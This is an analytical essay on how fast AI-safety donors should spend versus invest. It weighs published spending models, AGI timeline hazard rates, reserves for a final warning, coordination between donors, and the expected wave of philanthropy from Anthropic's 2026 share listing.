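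Either model can also favour waiting if donors can invest in people as well as in shares. In a reply to a commenter, Dickens replaced money with labour. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it needed, that recruiting and training increased this labour by 20% a year, and that the median arrival date was 2050. The best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, then spend about 30% of it per decade on research. In Cook and Corlouer's second model, a funder builds up skills, trust and money, then uses them on work that helps at once but loses half its value in about 17 months. The funder should use up 5% to 10% of this capacity a year if the median is 2030, and no more than about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. Recruiting and training cost money, though, so a low rate in these versions doesn't mean that donors should save their money.

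### Objections and limits

Trammell thought Cook and Corlouer's approach was broadly right for a funder who controls the whole budget and whose spending doesn't change how AI developers behave, but that the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the model uses a different exponent for money spent after a final warning, so its comparison of spending before and after the warning depends on the unit of money. With exponents of 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, $100 million buys about three times as much research before the warning as after if spending is measured in millions of dollars, and a hundred times as much if it is measured in dollars. Cook accepted the point but noted that the main results assume no spending after a warning. He hadn't yet worked through Trammell's other corrections.

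Another reader thought that spending so much faster would obviously be a bad idea, and wondered which part of the model was wrong. One possibility is the model's assumption that extra spending always does some good. Real funders might run out of worthwhile grants, or get a reputation for wasting money. At 30% a year, the $4 billion fund would have spent $1.2 billion in its first year, fifteen times what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI risk in 2021.

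Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines, is that it counts only research the funder pays for. This omission has little effect if universities and companies do little safety research. If they do a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. Between these extremes, the recommended rates could be too high or too low.

Cook and Corlouer also list things their model holds fixed that probably change. The model assumes that AI progress doesn't make safety research cheaper, although AI assistants might. It assumes that returns to spending always diminish at the same rate, although funders in 2022 lacked staff to check grants and large projects to fund, and could expect both to improve. It also assumes that the fund grows smoothly, although a single new billionaire donor can double it. They experimented with new donors arriving over time and doubted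 that this would change the results much. The model also leaves out the possibility that spending delays AGI, but they thought this omission made little difference if AGI was close.

### Running the models again

A search found no rerun of either model with forecasts from 2025 or 2026. The latest run found is from December 2022. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) compared a median AI timeline of 2027 with Metaculus's median at the time, 2039, mainly to estimate the value of better forecasts. He concluded that funders were spending too slowly even if the later date was right. He had planned a follow-up that assumed less money and shorter timelines, but later commented that he had not computed results with a corrected model.

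Today's forecasts would raise the recommended rates. The shortest median in Cook and Corlouer's table was eight years away, and the current Metaculus median for general AI is about four years away. Halving the wait from eight years to four raises the best rate from 12% to 24% in the linear version with a constant hazard, a δ of 2% and growth of 8.5%. A long tail of late dates would lower that rate, as it does in the simpler model.

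The right fund size to assume is less clear. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the fund is smaller and its past growth is slower, and both changes lower the recommended rate in Cook and Corlouer's tests. AI company employees plan to donate shares that could more than replace that money, which would raise the rate again.

Dickens's model would need a new design as well as new numbers, because AGI with a median arrival date four years away would more likely than not come before the donors made their second decision.

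## Is it worth holding money back for better information or a final warning?

Both models assume that donors already know what to fund. Real donors are often unsure, and waiting a year may show them which of several grants is best. Money might also do more good than usual in the last months before transformative AI arrives, if donors could tell that those months had begun.

### One good grant and one weaker one

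Suppose a donor can fund either of two research groups. One would do 1 unit of good with the money and the other 0.4, but nobody can tell which is which until both publish results next year. If the donor gives now, the expected good is 0.7, however the money is split. If the donor invests the money at 5% and funds the better group next year, the expected good is 1.05(1 − *h*), where *h* is the chance that the window closes during the year. Waiting is better if *h* is below about 33%.

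A 33% chance over one year corresponds to a continuous hazard of 41%. The Metaculus forecast for general AI starts at a hazard of 22%, so a donor who relies on it should wait. The November forecast for TED-AI implied a hazard between 40% and 97%. A donor whose window closes at that stage gains almost nothing by waiting and may lose a lot.

The table gives the highest yearly chance of closing at which waiting is still worthwhile. This limit depends on how much the two grants differ and how long the donor must wait to tell them apart.

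| Value of the weaker grant | Results after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 10% | 7% |

Choosing between two good grants is rarely worth a long delay. Unreliable evidence also lowers the limit. If next year's results point to the better group only three times out of four, the limit in the original example falls from 33% to 22%, just above the 20% chance the Metaculus forecast gives for the first year.

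The donor gains from this information only once. After the results are out, waiting another year brings only the investment return, which the donor should again compare with the hazard.

### What the freedom to change one's mind is worth

In the 2025 debate about shares in AI companies, one commenter used invented numbers to weigh the loss from delay against the gain from learning. In the example, $1 for the commenter's favourite cause now is worth as much as $1.70 for the same cause in a year. But the commenter might prefer something else by then, so $1.40 to spend on anything in a year would be worth as much as $1.70 restricted to today's favourite. The shares would therefore need to return only 40% in the year to justify waiting, instead of 70%.

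With these numbers, being free to choose later makes next year's dollar worth 21% more. In the two-grant example, knowing which group is better makes it worth 43% more. Either gain could change a real decision. If Anthropic's shares rose fivefold in four years, they would gain about 50% a year (a continuous rate of 40%), which would justify waiting only if the commenter can change causes.

The participant who first raised the point had made a similar mistake with their own money. They had put a good part of their wealth in a donor-advised fund, then came to think the best opportunities were ones such a fund can't pay for. They expected donors to regret some of this year's grants next year, but didn't think this outweighed the reasons for giving early.

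Another participant drew the opposite lesson. The fund's owner had only postponed the choice of where to give, and having to pick a grant that year might have led them to discover the political opportunities in time. A further reply suggested that the owner could partly remedy this by paying for a charity that another donor wanted to support, while that donor gave the same amount to a political group.

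### Learning by giving

The two-grant example assumes that the results appear whether or not the donor gives. Several people in the debate objected that people in the field will know more next year mainly because of the work they do this year, and they can do more of it if donors fund them. What they learn also helps other donors.

Suppose nobody will learn anything about the two groups unless someone funds them. A donor who gives nothing will then know no more in a year than now. With a 12% hazard, waiting yields 0.65 units, less than the 0.7 from giving everything now. A better plan is to give a tenth of the money now, split between the groups, and later give the rest to whichever does better. If the small grants are enough to reveal which group is better, this plan yields 0.91 units.

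Carol N makes the same case for large donors, arguing that giving more now lets them evaluate more past grants and correct their methods more often. She doubts that going quickly from small grants to huge ones works well, and cites the billionaire MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of a donor who has tried this.

Donors can also pay for the information directly. One participant advised unsure donors to list the questions whose answers would radically change their strategy, and then fund projects that might answer them. This is more useful than waiting in the hope of becoming wiser, because the donor knows when to expect an answer and can tell whether the wait was worthwhile.

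The same participant thought that better knowledge would mostly come too late for new projects to mature. Whether this is right depends on how the hazard changes over time. If the hazard is constant, delay hurts slow projects no more than quick ones, so the 33% limit applies to both. But if the window will certainly close in three and a half years, the project must start within six months, and results that appear in twelve months will come too late to help choose it.

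Another reply pointed out that information keeps improving until AI arrives, when everybody knows who built it but money can no longer affect the outcome. The value of better information, considered alone, would therefore justify waiting until then. The calculation avoids this mistake only if the donor repeats it each year and counts what they are likely to learn in the next year, rather than what they learned in the last one.

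### What a better forecast is worth

Donors may also learn when AI will arrive. Cook used his and Corlouer's model to estimate how much this would help a funder who changes the spending schedule in response. A funder who is nearly certain of a median date of 2039, and correctly becomes nearly certain of 2027, increases the chance of success by 40%. The opposite correction increases it by 20%. (These are relative gains, and one worked example gives 35% instead of 40%. Cook also writes that funders who are wrongly confident of an early date have the most to gain, especially if the problem is hard, so it isn't clear which mistake is worse.)

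A funder gains almost nothing from information that changes its confidence in the early forecast by less than ten percentage points, and even a move from 40% to 60% hardly matters. So forecasting research is most useful to funders who hold a strong view on weak grounds.

The simple spending rule gives a smaller value for better information. The trustees of the $1 billion fund think the hazard is equally likely to be 30% or 2%. With η at 1 and δ at 1%, learning the true hazard today would let them do as much good as if their fund were about 12% larger. They can keep giving while they find out, spending 5.5% a year and changing the rate when they know more.

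Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to learn which hazard rate is correct, because if it is the higher one, the trustees may find out only when it is too late to spend the money effectively.

### Money for the last months

In this debate, a *fire alarm* is a sign that AGI is very close. Cook and Corlouer's main results for the Center on Long-Term Risk assume there won't be one, but they also tested what happens if there is. If a six-month warning lets the funder spend 10% of the money, the discounted chance of success is 36% higher than without a warning. If a one-year warning lets the funder spend 20%, it is 56% higher. Starting from a 32% chance without a warning, as in their standard case, the chance would rise to about 43% with the six-month warning or 49% with the one-year warning.

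The best plan was to spend faster before this period rather than save more for it, which seems to have surprised Cook and Corlouer. Their assumptions suggest why. They assume that the returns to hurried spending diminish so steeply that ten times as much money buys only 12% more research and 26% more influence in those months. A funder who enters the period with half as much money therefore loses only 3% of the research and 7% of the influence it would otherwise have added during it. Earlier work also makes the hurried work more productive. Doubling the research done before the warning increases the research done after it by 23%, and people in a panic may turn to organisations they already trust.

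In his later runs with random inputs, Cook expected a warning to lower the best spending rate instead. But in those runs, money spent after a warning was as productive as money spent before it. The two results are compatible. If money spent in a hurry after a warning achieves little, the funder should spend early and keep a small reserve. If it achieves as much as any other money, a large reserve is worth more.

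There are arguments for both assumptions. After a warning, donors might panic and duplicate each other's work, AI companies might shut outsiders out of secure projects, and people who think AGI is near might care less about pay. But donors would also know what AGI looks like, and could carry out plans made in advance and take risks that would have ruined their reputation before the warning. Cook and Corlouer expected the disadvantages to be greater. Trammell's objection about the unit of money applies directly to the 36% and 56% figures, because they compare spending before and after a warning. These figures are therefore much weaker evidence than the direction of the results.

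A large fund may not need a separate reserve. Trustees who face a 12% hazard and follow the spending rule give away 13% a year. With a 5% return, they still have 79% of their money after three years and 67% after five, far more than the 10% or 20% that Cook and Corlouer expect a funder could spend in time. But the trustees would lack people who can turn money into useful work within six months.

A small donor who would otherwise give everything now has a real choice. Let *p* be the share of the reserve that the donor can expect to spend in time, allowing for the chance of missing the warning, and let *m* be the good done by each dollar spent then, compared with a dollar given today. With a constant hazard, holding a reserve is better if

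pm > 1 − (r − δ) / h

With a 5% return, a δ of 1% and a 12% hazard, the right-hand side is 0.67. If *p* is one half, holding a dollar back is worthwhile only if it does at least a third more good after the warning than today, and if *p* is one tenth, it must do almost seven times as much good.

A much higher return changes the answer. In Forethought's podcast, MacAskill and Davidson suggest that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times. If a reserve grows tenfold before the warning, *pm* needs to be only 0.1, or higher if the shares might crash first. But *m* will be lower if other donors' investments have grown as much.

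### Would donors recognise the warning?

In the model, the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is, and no earlier warning turns out to be false. Cook and Corlouer limit how much the funder can spend, to allow for some doubt about the real warning and because some assets are hard to sell and transactions can be slow. Their best guess for the limit is 10% of the money, but they think anything from 1% to 50% is plausible.

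They based the length of the warning on the lead that a cautious AI company might have over a less cautious rival, which they guessed would be six months. If the cautious company builds AGI but holds it back for safety reasons, the warning lasts until the rival catches up. The warning would start inside the company, so if outside donors took three months to hear of the system and confirm what it could do, they would have only three months left.

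Longterm Wiki's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* summarises an essay in which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no clear signal will come. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. Without one, people who are privately worried may see others looking calm and conclude that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

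The forecasts of 2026 fit the claim that the signal will be unclear, though they don't suggest that everyone will stay calm. Between August and November, the AI Futures Project went from thinking progress was slower than in its scenario *AI 2027* to thinking the speedup from AI was ahead of the scenario, mainly because of one METR report whose estimates were very uncertain. Mowshowitz drew a more cautious conclusion from the same news, and there was no warning in bond yields.

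A donor waiting for a final warning could reasonably have asked whether this was the one. Even by the Project's own forecast for TED-AI, a donor who spent their whole reserve within a year would have had a roughly even chance of spending it too early.

False warnings make a reserve less valuable. Suppose true and false warnings each have a 12% chance of coming per year, the donor spends everything at whichever comes first, and money spent in haste after a false warning does half as much good as money given today. Even if the donor never misses a warning, holding money back is worthwhile only if a dollar spent after a true warning does at least 1.17 times as much good as a dollar given today. Without false warnings, the threshold would be 0.67 times.

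Trustees can reduce this risk by treating a warning as an increase in the hazard rate instead of a date. With η at 1, if news shortens the expected discounted window from eighteen years to six, they should raise their spending rate from 5.5% to about 17%, and lower it again if the news proves wrong. They would still have most of their money if AI took longer. The later proposal to spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion is harder to adjust in this way, because its supporters must first recognise that the explosion has begun.

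A written plan could help by stating which events would trigger more spending and which organisations would receive it. Forethought's episode also discusses giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution, so that the owner can't decide to keep it if their values later change. But a constitution that is too specific would prevent the foundation from using what it learns while it waits.

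## Should one donor spend at the rate that suits all donors together?

The spending formula and both published models describe a single funder who controls all the money for a cause. If AI safety donors together hold $10 billion, the hazard is 12%, δ is 1% and η is 1, they should spend 13% of it this year, or $1.3 billion. An engineer with $100,000 should instead give all of it at whatever time a dollar does the most good. The engineer's gift is too small to change what the next dollar achieves, so spreading it over several years gains nothing.

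### A test for small donors

Suppose the other donors spend a constant share *x* of the field's money each year. Their money and their grants then grow at r − x, and the value of the next dollar falls by η(r − x) a year. That is the crowding rate, *c*. If money is worthless after arrival, waiting pays when r > δ + c + h, which rearranges to

x > [δ + h − (1 − η)r] / η

The right-hand side is *s*, the best spending rate for a pooled fund. So a small donor should save everything if the field is spending faster than *s*, and give everything now if the field is spending more slowly.

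Each year the engineer waits reduces the good the money could do by about 9% if the field in the example spends 4% a year, but increases it by about 7% if the field spends 20%. At a 12% hazard, the spending rate that Cook and Corlouer estimated for 2022, at most 3%, is far too slow.

The test can fail when many donors apply it at once. Suppose small donors hold $2 billion of the $10 billion, and the field is spending $400 million a year. If the small donors all give everything now, total spending rises to $2.4 billion, above the best figure of $1.3 billion. Together they should give only about $900 million this year. A small donor therefore needs to guess what similar donors are about to give, as well as what the large funders are giving.

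### A patient funder and an impatient one

Donors may also disagree about the best rate. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell models two funders of the same good, each with a fixed sum that they will eventually spend on it. They earn the same return, and both care about total spending, whoever pays for it. They differ only in their discount rates, and each can see and respond to the other's spending.

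Donors do seem to differ in how much they prefer earlier benefits. Trammell cites a survey in which 377 people connected with effective altruism answered a question about time preference. Of these, 44% reported no preference for earlier benefits, and 10% reported a discount rate of 5% a year or more.

If the two funders had the same discount rate, it wouldn't matter who paid in which year. If their rates differ even slightly, the simplest outcome is that the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, while the patient funder invests everything and then takes over. From the patient funder's point of view, the impatient one is already spending too much in the early years, so an extra dollar does more good later.

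At η = 1, the patient funder starts spending after

t* = ln[1 + (F₁δ₁ / F₂δ₂) × e^(δ₂/δ₁ − 1)] / δ₁

years, where F₁ and δ₁ are the impatient funder's money and discount rate, and F₂ and δ₂ are the patient funder's. Suppose the impatient funder has $9 billion and discounts at 5%, and the patient one has $1 billion and discounts at 1%. The patient funder then invests for 61 years. At a 5% return, its $1 billion grows to about $21 billion.

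If both funders had to fix their plans at the start, the patient one would wait 77 years before spending. Without that commitment it starts sooner, because the impatient funder can run down its money early, knowing that the other will have to step in. Yearly spending then drops by 55% at the handover, though both would prefer a smoother path. Trammell finds many other equilibria in this game, including cooperative ones that are better for both. The equilibrium with a complete division is the only one that matches how the funders would behave if the end date were distant but fixed.

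A patient funder gains more from waiting if it holds a smaller share of the money. It waits longer for the impatient money to run out, and its dollars then do more good relative to what they would have done earlier. Trammell shows that a legal minimum payout can be almost as bad for a very small patient funder as losing the whole fund, even if the minimum is the rate it would choose as the only funder.

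### A deadline that both funders share

AI arrival would end the game for both funders, so adding *h* to both discount rates in Trammell's formula gives the new handover date. His paper doesn't include this calculation. The table gives the results for the same two funders, assuming that money is worthless after arrival. The last column, calculated from the same model, shows how many times larger the patient fund would have to be to do as well, by its own standards, if it spent at the impatient funder's rate instead of waiting.

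| Hazard per year | Years the patient funder invests | Chance the window is still open then | Value of waiting, as a multiple of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61 | 100% | 45 |
| 2% | 36 | 48% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 24 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 12% | 14 | 19% | 1.09 |

With no hazard, the impatient funder discounts at 5% and the patient one at 1%. A hazard of 12% raises these rates to 17% and 13%, so the two funders want nearly the same spending schedule and have little to gain by dividing it between them. The hazard also leads the impatient funder to empty its fund sooner, so the patient funder takes over earlier.

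A hazard also greatly reduces the advantage of having a small share of the money. With no hazard, waiting benefits a patient funder with 1% of the money as much as multiplying its fund by 195 would. With a 12% hazard, the multiple is only 1.18.

In AI safety, donors probably disagree more about the hazard than about patience, and in this game the two disagreements have the same effect. Suppose two funders have equal sums and a δ of 1%, but one believes the hazard is 30% and the other 2%. If neither changes its mind, the second should invest everything for about five years while the first spends. In practice, if those years passed without transformative AI arriving, the first would probably lower its estimate and so spend more slowly.

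### Do investors already pay for the risk?

Trammell once told a reader that a higher risk of extinction isn't necessarily a reason to spend more. Interest rates should rise by about as much as the yearly chance of extinction, so a donor who would have invested without the extra risk should still invest.

He limited this to donors who fund something other than reducing the risk, and donors who can reduce the risk only in the year they spend and will face a similar risk the next year. He accepted that in other cases a higher risk could be a reason to spend more, and claimed only that the overall effect is ambiguous.

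For a small donor, the argument holds if investors share the donor's beliefs, because the return *r* and the hazard *h* then rise together in the condition for waiting. But real bond yields of about 3% are too low to compensate for a 12% hazard, so a donor who believes the hazard is that high bears most of the risk without compensation.

A pooled fund should spend faster even with full compensation. If the return rises by *h*, the best spending rate under the formula also rises by exactly *h*, whatever the value of η. Yearly grants then grow or shrink at the same rate as before, but they start from a higher level because the fund earns more while the window stays open. Trammell's argument is therefore a better guide for one small donor than for all donors together.

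### What AI companies' owners have pledged

The amount of money in the field has become much harder to judge since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

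Anthropic's seven co-founders are now each worth more than $20 billion, and all have pledged to give away 80% of their personal equity, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports. If nearly all of that wealth is Anthropic stock, the pledges come to at least $112 billion. Other employees have pledged shares that could be worth billions more, and Anthropic has promised to match their gifts.

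Much of this money isn't available yet. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). If the same limit applied to the founders' pledged shares, the founders could have raised about $11 billion from them that day. A commenter in an online discussion of the listing pointed out that the founders' pledges are not legally binding.

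Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan 2026) describes this as a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and OpenAI has not yet done so. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* cites a wider range, $37 billion to $100 billion a year, from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025 (Fortune 2026).

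Coefficient Giving is already growing quickly. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, having increased its giving by more than half. According to BusinessDay, it expects to grow by half in both 2026 and 2027, to about $1.5 billion and then $2.3 billion. It may already be ahead of that, since in July it announced $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, on top of its AI grants of about $1 billion.

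### How the expected money affects crowding

Suppose AI safety spending is $1 billion a year today and new donors add $40 billion a year across all causes within three years. The table shows the effect on AI safety at η = 1. The break-even return is based on a 12% hazard, a δ of 1% and no value after arrival.

| Share of new money going to AI safety | Yearly spending in three years | Crowding rate, *c* | Break-even return |
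|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 0% | 13% |
| 1% | $1.4 billion | 11% | 24% |
| 5% | $3 billion | 37% | 50% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 54% | 67% |

The case for waiting would be much weaker if even a small share of the new money went to AI safety. A donor whose shares gain 20% a year should keep them if none of the new money goes to AI safety, but should give now if 1% does.

The test for small donors leads to the same conclusion. Spending of $1 billion is 13% of $7.7 billion, so the field is spending too slowly if donors intend more than $7.7 billion for AI safety. About 7% of the founders' pledges would reach that amount on its own. Donors with cash can correct this by spending more now, while owners who can't sell yet have to wait.

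### If the money is late or never comes

A crash in AI shares could destroy much of the expected money before anyone gives it. Suppose spending on AI safety has only an even chance of tripling in three years, and otherwise stays the same. A dollar kept until then does either a third as much good as a dollar given today or just as much, so two thirds as much on average. The crowding rate is then about 14% a year, less than half of the 37% in the table, and the break-even return is 27%. The donor whose shares gain 20% a year should give now only if the chance of spending tripling is above about 28%.

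A grant to a new organisation that will need the expected money to survive is riskier than a grant to a project that today's gift can pay for in full. One commenter recalled that people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX's money became available, and that a few months later that money was gone and more groups were competing for the remaining funding.

New donors may also keep most of their money invested. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* predicts that their payout rates will end up closer to the minimum than the maximum. If the founders set aside 5% of their pledges, or $5.6 billion, for AI safety and paid out only the legal minimum of 5% a year, they would add only $280 million a year. If that increase took three years, *c* would be about 8% and the break-even return 21%, so an owner of shares that gain 20% would have little reason to give sooner.

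### If the money goes elsewhere

Many of these donors care about other causes. Fortune reports that a fundraising campaign against factory farming that reached out to AI company employees raised $2.3 million, and that donors claimed its first $250,000 of matching money in less than two days. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicts that tens of billions of dollars will reach a movement whose causes range from bed nets to shrimp welfare. Money given to those causes raises *c* there but not in AI safety. But 80,000 Hours reports that hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned about AI safety, so it seems likely that some of the money will go to that cause.

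Funding will also crowd some areas of AI safety more than others. Several people who discussed the listing expected Anthropic's money to go mostly to technical research and to avoid groups that want to restrict AI companies. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, can't fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

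For a project that the new donors will ignore, *c* may be close to zero, and their arrival is no reason to fund it sooner. An independent donor might learn which projects the new donors leave out by waiting a year. With a 12% hazard, a δ of 1% and a 5% return, waiting that year would lose about 8% of the good the gift could do, so the donor should wait only if the new information is likely to more than make up for that loss.
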